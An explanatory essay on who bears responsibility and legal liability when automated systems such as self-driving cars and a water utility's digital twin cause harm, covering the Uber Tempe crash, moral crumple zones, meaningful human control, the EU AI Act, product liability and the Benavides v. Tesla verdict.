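The US National Transportation Safety Board set out the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which at 45 miles per hour is about 110 metres away. It kept tracking her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could not brake hard enough within its limits to avoid it, and Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the operator. Uber had also deactivated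 the Volvo's own emergency braking.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber rarely reviewed the footage from the cameras in its cars, and it had cut the crew from two operators to one. The NTSB's chair called the crash "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture'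 for self-driving fatality* (2019).

The human-factors consultant Marc Green finds it inexplicable that the NTSB put the driver first and Uber second among the causes of the crash. In *Death By Uber 4* he argues that anyone would have lost vigilance after the car's 72 routine trips around the test route. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, which can be true even if Green is right about vigilance. The agency doesn't assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages, but a newspaper reader could easily mistake "probable cause" for a verdict.

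Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and took more than ninety test cars off Arizona's roads, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In March 2019 prosecutors said they did not plan to charge the company, but in September 2020 they charged its operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023).

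### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control. The metaphor comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the human protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the instrument the operators relied on was misleading. The automation had better information than they did, but the press still blamed human error in early headlines.

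A rule can create a crumple zone in advance. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be judged to have failed. A contract under which "the operator shall verify all inputs before approval" would put the operator of a digital twin in the same position.

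Vasquez fits the idea only in part. She had a brake and a steering wheel, and her job was to watch the road, so some of the blame was hers. The outcome does fit, because many people's decisions contributed to the death but prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat. In her article, published before the charges, Elish noted that Tempe's police chief had said within days of the death that Uber was probably not at fault.

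The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and plaintiffs and journalists blamed the manufacturer and its software. Elish points out that, unlike in cases where the operator was blamed, the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and the technicians had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned.

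The night operator's position is worse than theirs, because a water outage becomes public within an hour. Her decision record might make it worse still, because it contains her name, the time of her approval and the 40 seconds she took, but has no entry for the supplier's decision, perhaps two years earlier, to accept stale readings. Companies should record who made the main design decisions, and why, in as much detail as they record the operator's clicks.

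Some practitioners would hold the operator responsible on principle. Promise Akwaowo, an automation specialist at Royal Mail Group, writes for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, that organisations should ensure "responsibility never lies anywhere but with the human in the loop". He is mainly warning companies not to use software to avoid responsibility, and he also calls for training and clear points of control. Taken literally, though, his rule would have made Vasquez responsible for the braking system that Uber switched off.

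### How people share out blame

Elish worked from newspaper coverage and accident reports, but psychologists have tested a similar idea in experiments. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) described imaginary accidents in which a car with two drivers sharing control killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, as happened in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

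The results were different when people judged a human and an AI system doing the same job. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports two experiments on bail advice and decisions, each with 200 participants. Participants blamed the human and the AI system about equally and expected both to justify their decisions, but they gave the human more responsibility for what ought to happen next.

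Approving a digital twin's recommendation is more like sharing control of a car with software than like making the bail decisions. If the public reacts as Awad's participants did, people would blame the software less when an operator approved its recommendation hastily. But those participants made quick judgements about written scenarios. A regulator with a full decision record and several months to read it may judge quite differently, as the Therac-25 case suggests.

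### Meaningful human control

Putting a person in the loop can merely provide someone to blame, so an organisation needs a better test of whether people are really in control. One comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners demand "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turns that phrase into two conditions. It argues that being in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to change anything that matters.

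The first condition is tracking. The system's behaviour has to respond to changes in the relevant facts and in the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. One system that fails this condition is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background, so it gave the wrong answer when shown a husky in the snow.

The pump decision did not respond to the facts, because the true pressure at sensor 17 was 31 psi at 02:05, but the twin would have received 45 whether the truth was 45, 31 or zero. It may not respond to the relevant reasons either. If a dialysis clinic opened in the district, the company would have a strong reason to be more careful about stopping the pump, but a twin that only minimises energy costs while keeping pressure above a fixed limit would still make the same recommendation.

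The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Philosophers apply the same idea to drunk drivers, who may be unable to drive safely when they crash but are responsible because they chose to drink beforehand.

At the water company, the operator knows that people may blame her but doesn't know that the twin accepts stale data. The supplier's programmers know how the software treats old readings but may never have considered a district's water supply their concern. The manager who approved the twin could have met both requirements by asking the supplier what happens when a sensor freezes. If the supplier concealed the answer, responsibility traces back to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have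 a duty to check whether a system will let them do their job properly, and designers a duty to make such checks possible.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A twin that adjusts pumps by itself within well-tested limits might be under better human control than one whose operator approves 60 recommendations a night without seeing the data.

The test's tracing condition needs only one person with the right understanding, so an expert at the supplier could satisfy it even if nobody in the control room had that understanding. Tracking depends on whose reasons count, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open. For example, customers want steady pressure, while the finance department wants lower electricity bills. Kozlovski (2025) writes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that meaningful human control has remained relatively vague and contested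 in law.

### Could the twin answer for itself?

Performing a task doesn't make a digital twin responsible for the result. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that a responsible person is a fitting target for praise, anger or punishment, and that these responses make no sense towards something they can't affect. Although nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase, even though it can suffer, they think the ability to suffer is necessary for moral responsibility, and today's machines lack it.

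For Kiener, an answerable person explains what caused the harm, gives the reasons that seemed good to them at the time, and assures the victims that they take the harm seriously. A twin with a language model could produce a fluent explanation of the outage and even an apology, but the apology can't give the victims that assurance if the software has no concern for them and loses nothing whatever the victims decide.

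Lauwaert and Oimann don't rule out a change. They imagine a scientist who gradually replaces a person's nerve cells with microchips that do exactly the same job, and ask whether it would still be absurd to think a machine could feel pain. They also point out that societies have extended rights to groups whose claims earlier generations dismissed.

The best case for making machines answerable does not depend on whether they have feelings. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can confer to solve practical problems. Companies already have legal personality, although no one supposes that they feel shame. The paper describes AI agents that keep running after their owner has died, or whose owners hide behind shell companies. When there is no human operator to pursue, having an artificial "person" to sanction may be more useful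 than having nobody.

Legal personhood is a serious proposal for agents that have no owner, but a water company's twin has an owner, a supplier and an operator, all of whom can be identified. Making the twin a legal person would give them a way to avoid liability. If the twin's only asset were a $1 million insurance policy and an outage cost the district $5 million, the victims could recover no more than $1 million unless they could still claim against the company. A company also has directors, who can explain a decision to a regulator and lose their jobs over it. A twin would need somebody to do that on its behalf, and that person might as well be responsible from the start.

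### A responsibility table for the pump

Calling a digital twin "automated" does not show which parts of the work people still do. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. *Digital Twin* (Agrawal, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar scheme for twins, with five levels of automation for each of the roles of observer, analyst, decision maker and action executor.

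In the pump example, the twin acquires and analyses the data by itself, proposes a decision for a person to approve, and then carries it out. The company could divide the human duties like this:

| Party | Function | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner, the manager in charge of sensors | Acquiring information | Repair faulty sensors or take them out of service |
| Modeller, the company's own engineer | Analysing | Calibrate the model and test where it fails |
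| Supplier | Analysing and deciding | Reject stale readings, or show the operator a warning |
| Operator | Deciding | Check each recommendation, then approve or reject it |
| Shift manager | Deciding | Keep the workload low enough for proper checks |
| Asset owner, the executive in charge of the network | Acting | Decide what the twin may control and what protects the pumps |

Assigning someone a duty achieves little if they can't perform it, so the next table shows whether each party had the knowledge, authority, time and means to prevent the outage.

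| Party | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Yes, if this type of sensor had frozen before | Yes | Weeks | Yes, with a repair budget |
| Modeller | Could have learned it from a test | Could object, but not change the code | Months | Could test, but not fix |
| Supplier | Yes, its software marked the reading "uncertain" | Yes | Months | Yes |
| Operator | No, the screen showed "24 psi" in green | Yes | Minutes at most | No sensor history on the screen |
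| Shift manager | Knew how many approvals each night involved | Over staffing, but not software | Weeks | Could add staff or postpone routine stops |
| Asset owner | Only if somebody had reported the risk | Yes | Months | Yes |

The supplier is the only party that clearly meets every criterion. The data owner comes close if there were earlier failures. The operator had the authority to reject the recommendation, but nothing indicated that she should. If the screen had shown "sensor 17: reading 20 minutes old" in red, the assessment of her responsibility would be very different, and an approval after 40 seconds would be hard to defend.

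The time column can show that a duty is impossible to perform. Suppose an operator needs ten minutes to inspect the sensor histories behind each recommendation and receives 60 recommendations a night. Checking them all would take ten hours, but her shift lasts eight. The company must then reduce the number of checks, add staff or have the software do the checking. If it leaves the duty in her job description anyway, she becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who could be blamed for errors she had no time to catch.

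When someone has a duty they can't perform, the company can supply what is missing or move the duty to someone else. The modeller in this table can find the fault but not fix it. A contract requiring the supplier to respond to the modeller's test results within 30 days would solve that.

When several people share a decision, it is hard to make one person answer for all of it. Suppose three managers vote on whether to stop a pump for repairs, which company rules allow only if the pressure will hold and the repair is urgent. The first manager thinks both are true, the second thinks only that the pressure will hold, and the third thinks only that the repair is urgent. Each condition wins by two votes to one, so the pump stops, although two of the three managers would have kept it running. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a proof by Braham and van Hees that if a procedure of this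 sort never leaves a responsibility gap and never fragments responsibility, a single person must determine the outcome. The proof doesn't apply directly to a digital twin, which isn't a committee, but it suggests that a company that wants several people to have a real say should expect to divide responsibility among them and should write down the division.

### Fixing the duties before use

An assurance case is one way to record how responsibility is divided. To argue that a system has a desirable property, engineers state a goal, break it into specific claims and attach evidence to each. The Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* describes an open-source tool that the Alan Turing Institute and several partners have built for making such cases for digital twins. Their case studies involve the British Antarctic Survey and a project on twins of the heart and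 blood vessels.

The format connects claims to evidence. The water company can add the name of the person who must keep each claim true. For the goal "stopping a pump on the twin's advice will not cut off a district", part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The twin rejects pressure readings more than five minutes old | Test with 50 delayed signals | Supplier's product manager |
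| Someone repairs or disconnects a faulty sensor within a day | Maintenance records for the past year | Data owner |
| Operators have time to check every recommendation with a warning | Timings from four weeks of night shifts | Shift manager |
| The pump restarts by itself if pressure falls below 20 psi | Monthly test, using a second sensor | Asset owner |

Model 4.2 would have failed the first test, and the company would have learned about stale readings before the twin advised anyone. The person named beside the claim would then have had to fix the software or explain why the twin should go into service unfixed. After an outage, that person's signature is evidence of who accepted the risk and what they knew at the time.

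An assurance case covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. A test for delayed signals, for instance, would miss a frozen sensor that keeps sending the same reading with new timestamps. Someone who didn't write the case should look for such omissions, because the people who wrote it have an interest in getting the twin approved.

The case also goes out of date. Once the supplier replaces model 4.2 with 4.3, the old test results no longer support the first claim, and a new clinic in the district may make the fourth claim inadequate. Keeping the case up to date would suit one of Thompson's overseers. The company would name one person to reopen it after every software update, sensor failure or change in the network, and authorise that person to take the twin out of service until the evidence is current again.

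## What does the law require, and who is liable for harm?

Lawmakers wrote most of the rules that apply to digital twins for other things, such as AI systems, defective products or careless people. In the European Union, the AI Act sets out what suppliers and operating organisations must do before anything goes wrong, and the Product Liability Directive lets some victims claim compensation afterwards. English and US courts rely more on contract and negligence. In practice, the supplier or the organisation that runs the physical system is more likely to pay than the individual operator.

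### When a twin counts as AI

The AI Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, describes a system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may keep adapting after delivery, but it doesn't have to.

A twin built purely on physics may fall outside this definition. Suppose the water company's twin contains only EPANET's equations and an engineer's rule to stop the pump whenever the forecast pressure is at least 24 psi. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes at the front of an EU law) excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, so this twin probably isn't an AI system. If the twin had instead learned when to stop the pump from three winters of data, it would almost certainly be an AI system.

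Many real twins fall in between. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude physics-based simulations from the definition of AI, even if they use machine learning to run faster or to estimate parameters for established equations. This seems to exempt many surrogate models and much automatic recalibration. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and they are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The surrogate that failed when firefighters opened the hydrants would mislead an operator just as badly whether or not it counted as AI.

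An AI system doesn't have to learn, either. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added a list of AI technologies that outside assessors may be qualified to check, including systems based on expert knowledge and on "search and optimisation". A twin that searches thousands of pump schedules for the cheapest one might therefore be an AI system even if it never learns anything, though the list only sorts systems that already meet the definition.

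### Which twins are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties that matter for a twin apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including use as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure may endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, automation or convenience doesn't qualify, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

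The Act lets the supplier define the pump twin's intended purpose, but describing it as a tool for cutting electricity bills wouldn't settle the matter. A wrong recommendation can endanger health by cutting off a hospital's water or contaminating the supply. The supplier's best reply would be that something else prevents the harm. If the pump reliably restarts by itself when pressure falls too low, a bad recommendation may be expensive without being dangerous.

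An older recital lists systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component. It also describes safety components as things infrastructure can function without, which would suggest that a twin scheduling the pumps all day isn't one. The amended wording, which is based on what happens when the component fails, seems the better guide. No court can have settled the point, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

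Even a system on the list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The supplier has to document that assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. A supplier would find it hard to argue that a twin doesn't materially influence decisions if the operator approves its recommendations in 40 seconds.

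Twins can also be high-risk because of the product they belong to. A twin of a patient's heart that guides treatment will often be a medical device, and if the device needs an outside assessment, its AI is high-risk too. The same rule used to apply to factory machinery, but the 2026 amendment moved that machinery to machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements. Annex III does not list railways, so a twin of a railway bridge like the one Varetti and colleagues simulated would fall mainly under railway law.

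### When the rules begin

The high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Parliament and Council signed the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

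| High-risk twin | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Safety component in water, gas, heating, electricity or road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of factory machinery | Equivalent machinery rules by 2 August 2028 |
| System on the market before its date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

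The exemption for older systems covers a whole model, including copies sold later. If the supplier sells one copy of model 4.2 in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without complying. If it then corrects how the software handles stale readings, it must decide whether the correction is a significant change. A simple timestamp check probably isn't, but a rewritten state estimator might be, and the supplier could then avoid the high-risk rules only by leaving the fault unfixed. A water company that buys a twin in 2027 should require compliance in the contract instead of relying on the Act.

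### What the supplier and the water company must do

The Act divides its duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. In the pump example, the supplier is the provider and the water company is the deployer. The night operator is neither, because the duties belong to her employer.

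The supplier must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, test the system on suitable data, document how it works, and make it record events automatically. It must tell the water company about the system's limits and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also make the system resilient to faults in its surroundings, such as a frozen pressure sensor, which is a common fault in water networks. After the sale, the supplier must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

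Suppliers of systems for infrastructure assess their own compliance. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometrics currently involves outside assessors. The supplier's documents therefore matter more to a buyer, who can't rely on an inspector having checked them.

The water company must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the twin performs, and suspend it if it seems dangerous. Where the company controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. Sensor 17 belongs to the company, so the supplier's failure to reject stale readings wouldn't excuse the company for supplying them. The company must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

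Companies often have little evidence that they have done this. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, points out that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It wants companies to show who the reviewer is, what authority that person has to decide, which conditions call for intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Either party can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The money goes to public funds, and the Act provides no compensation for anyone who lost their water supply.

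### How a water company becomes the provider

An organisation operating a digital twin takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that builds its own twin is the provider from the start.

The change of purpose is the easiest to miss. Suppose the supplier sells the twin only for planning next month's electricity purchases. A year later, the company's engineers find that the twin's pressure forecasts are good and begin using them to decide when a district can safely do without a pump. The company may now be the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody has changed any code and the company has never seen the system's inner workings.

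The 2026 amendment deals with this problem in more detail than the original Act. The first supplier stops being the provider of that system but has to cooperate with the new provider. Where relevant, it must hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A water company that finds such a sentence in the manual should treat it as a warning that the supplier will not have to help.

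The amendment also requires a written agreement between the provider and anyone who supplies it with a model, tool or component. If the pump twin's supplier builds a commercial language model into it, the supplier and the model's vendor must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will get. Most free and open-source components are exempt. Breaching the duty to cooperate or to make this agreement can now also lead to fines.

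### Six months of logs

Providers and deployers must both keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically. Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, sets this rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same rule for deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

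Deployers and providers must keep logs only if the logs are under their control. If the twin runs on the supplier's servers and the water company sees only a screen, the company may have no logs to keep. It would then depend on its supplier for the evidence in any dispute between them. The contract should give the company its own copy of the logs, ideally with each entry copied as it is recorded.

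Six months is also short compared with the time that people have to sue. Under the EU's product liability rules, a victim generally has three years from learning about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to compensation normally expires after ten years. A company could lawfully delete a log in July and receive a claim that depends on it in September. Ten years of full snapshots of the example twin would fit in 840 gigabytes, so storage is hardly an obstacle. Personal data are more likely to be a problem, because the company needs a reason to keep them that long.

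### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Unlike the AI Act, the directive doesn't distinguish between a digital twin that learns and one that only solves equations.

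The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products from after that date, but a correction in May 2026 included the 9th itself. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, and the effect of other products connected to it, such as sensors. The release of a better version, such as model 4.3, doesn't by itself prove that the previous version, 4.2, was defective, though the supplier's notes on why it wrote 4.3 might.

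Most people affected by the pump outage would still get nothing from this law. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A resident could claim for illness caused by contaminated water, including lost wages, or for a boiler that broke when the pressure failed. The laundry could not claim for a lost day's trade, nor could a family that only went a day without water.

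The supplier has several defences, such as showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A manufacturer can also normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the cause was software under its control or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. This exception partly offsets the incentive in the AI Act to leave an old model unchanged.

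A third party's contribution to the harm, such as the operator's hasty approval, wouldn't reduce what the supplier owes the resident, though the resident's own fault could. If the supplier's defective software and the operator's carelessness together caused €10,000 of harm, the resident could recover all €10,000 from the supplier, which could then try to recover part of it from the water company under national law.

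### If the log is missing

Suppose a resident falls ill after the outage and sues the supplier. She has a laboratory test of her tap water, a doctor's letter, and the company's notice that a pump stopped. If a court finds that this evidence makes her claim plausible, the supplier must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The court can limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the supplier to present the data in a form she can understand.

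The state of the log could change the case considerably:

| What has happened to the log | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| It shows the status "uncertain" and a screen with no warning | Strong direct evidence of a defect |
| It shows a red warning that the operator ignored | A much weaker case against the supplier |
| The supplier has it but doesn't disclose it | The court presumes a defect, unless the supplier proves otherwise |
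| The twin never recorded the sensor's status | Nothing to disclose, so the resident needs another presumption |
| The supplier deleted it after six months | The same, plus any national rules on lost evidence |
| Only the water company has it | The resident may have to sue the company too, or use national procedures |

If the log never existed, she has two other ways to get a presumption. One is to show that the twin didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against this kind of damage. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a twin without automatic logging would violate one of them. The supplier could argue that logs help people investigate harm but don't prevent it. She could reply that logs also help the supplier notice dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone. Both arguments are reasonable, and courts have not yet decided between them.

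She could instead show that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and that a defect is likely. A missing log would help her show the difficulty, but not that a defect is likely. For that, she might use evidence that a month later the supplier changed how the software handles stale readings.

Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused her illness if the illness is typical of such a defect. The supplier can rebut each presumption, but without a log it would have little evidence to use. If the warning did appear on the screen, the lack of a log harms the supplier more than it harms her.

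The laundry can't use any of this. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business that loses money in an outage therefore depends on its contract and on national law, which varies across the EU.

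### English law

The UK has neither of these EU laws. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues that deals with unintended harm. A senior judge chairs the taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology. The statement isn't binding, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges.

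Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that advised on it, summarises its conclusions in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* Parties to a contract can divide the risks of AI as they would any others. Where there is no contract, the main basis for liability is negligence. A careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model usually isn't liable for uses it could not foresee. In the pump example, the water company and the twin's supplier would be far more exposed to liability than the maker of any language model inside the twin.

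An employer is liable for wrongs that its staff commit at work, but not for the "wrongs" of software, which isn't a legal person. In the pump example, the water company is liable if the night operator was careless. But if she did everything a competent operator could have done with a green "24 psi" on the screen, a claimant has to find carelessness elsewhere, perhaps in how the company chose or tested the twin.

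A hospital can't avoid its duty to keep patients safe by hiring someone else. According to A&O Shearman, the statement concludes that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a supplier's diagnostic tool even if the trust took all reasonable steps. Shoosmiths notes that the trust could then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 Act. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a digital twin of a patient's heart. It is much less clear whether a water company owes its customers such a duty.

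According to Pinsent Masons, under the statement, the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does without that input. Letting the pump twin act under supervision instead of waiting for approval would therefore move some of the risk to the supplier, which should expect to charge for it.

Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI if a competent colleague would have used it. A similar argument could have been raised about Wivenhoe, where the engineers rarely used rainfall forecasts. But the statement doesn't cover the use of AI by public authorities, towards whom the law can be more lenient.

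Causation is easier to prove than it might appear. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. According to the final statement, they may sometimes ask instead whether the defendant materially contributed to the harm. That test would suit an outage caused by a sensor, a program and an approval together.

The biggest gap is in product liability. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective goods without proof of fault, but the statement concludes that software on its own is unlikely to count as goods. A resident of Leeds who fell ill would probably have to prove negligence, whereas a resident of Lyon would only have to prove a defect. The Law Commission plans to review the 1987 Act, including how it treats software.

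### US negligence and product law

Liability law in the United States is mostly state law. Negligence has the same basic elements as in England, but utilities have long had some protection from negligence claims. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a warehouse had burned down after a water company failed to supply enough pressure to the hydrants. The company had promised the city that it would supply the hydrants, but New York's highest court held that it owed no duty to the warehouse's owner. Not all other states follow this decision. Where a victim would lose against the utility, suing the digital twin's supplier may work better.

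The victim can sue the supplier under product liability law. In many states, a manufacturer is strictly liable for a dangerous defect in its product, however careful it was. Plaintiffs commonly allege a defective design or a failure to warn, and an operator's screen that doesn't show when a reading is out of date could support both claims. Courts disagree about whether software without hardware is a product, so the claim would be easier if the supplier sold the twin together with the pump controllers.

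### Benavides v. Tesla

The best recent example of a jury dividing fault between a person and automated software concerns a car, not a digital twin. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He had bent down to look for his dropped phone when the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

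Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She let the remaining product claims proceed and ruled that the plaintiffs could seek punitive damages because a reasonable jury could find "reckless disregard of human life", as Fortune (2025) reported. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* speculated that jurors might be more willing to blame a product's designers than its flawed users.

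In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The damages totaled $329 million, including $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla also owed 33% of the remaining $129 million in compensation, or about $43 million, which brought its total to $243 million. McGee had already settled and took no part in the trial. The jury's division of fault is consistent with the results of the experiments by Awad and colleagues, although it is only one verdict.

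In the criminal case over the death in Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the person behind the wheel. Under the EU's product liability directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims the whole $129 million of compensation, whatever the driver's share of the fault, but the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, filed a brief supporting Tesla that challenges only the punitive damages. The group argues that punitive damages are unavailable under strict liability if a manufacturer followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risks, or was less to blame than someone else, and that Tesla met all three conditions. It also argues that any punitive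 award should be no larger than the compensation. The punitive award in this case is nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

The argument about industry standards matters most for suppliers of digital twins. If the appeal court accepts it, following a logging standard would protect a supplier from punishment, though not from paying compensation. That protection might be easy to get, because the draft logging standards leave so much to the supplier's judgement.

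### The crash data Tesla said it didn't have

The parties also fought over crash data. After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally sends the company a "snapshot" of its sensor and Autopilot data, which engineers can use to reconstruct what the car detected and did. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs began asking for these data in May 2023. Tesla searched its indexes, found no snapshot from McGee's car, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

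In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, and that Tesla had had it ever since. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence and trying to delete it. Tesla called the failure a reasonable mistake, or at worst a negligent oversight.

The plaintiffs asked the judge to declare Tesla liable, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective, without leaving the question to the jury. US courts normally reserve such penalties for parties that act wilfully or in bad faith. The judge found no evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs spent retrieving them, according to TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent*.

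The plaintiffs said the data showed that the car's radar had detected the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact at 62 miles per hour. Tesla's lawyer told jurors that the same data proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been paying attention, The Spokesman-Review reported. Both claims can be true, which may help explain why the jury divided the fault.

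An EU court might have treated the missing snapshot more severely, because the directive's presumption about undisclosed evidence doesn't require bad faith. A log that a supplier's staff can't find could therefore damage its defence as much as one they hide. The plaintiffs in Florida got their evidence from the car itself, so the water company should copy the data from the pump controllers soon after an outage.

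### What contracts and insurance can shift

A contract between the water company and its supplier can determine which of them ultimately bears a loss. It can include an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses, and it usually limits how much the supplier will pay. It can also specify who keeps the logs, for how long, and who may see them. Whittaker cautions that such negotiations can work differently in practice. A small utility may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, which often cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees.

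Insurance spreads the cost further. Suppose that after a serious outage a court holds the company and the supplier each liable for the whole of €4 million in injury claims, and the victims collect it from the company. The supplier has agreed to an indemnity of up to €1 million, and the company's insurer covers up to €2 million:

| Who finally pays | If the supplier is solvent | If the supplier is bankrupt |
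|---|---|---|
| Supplier | €1 million | Nothing |
| Insurer | €2 million | €2 million |
| Water company | €1 million | €2 million |

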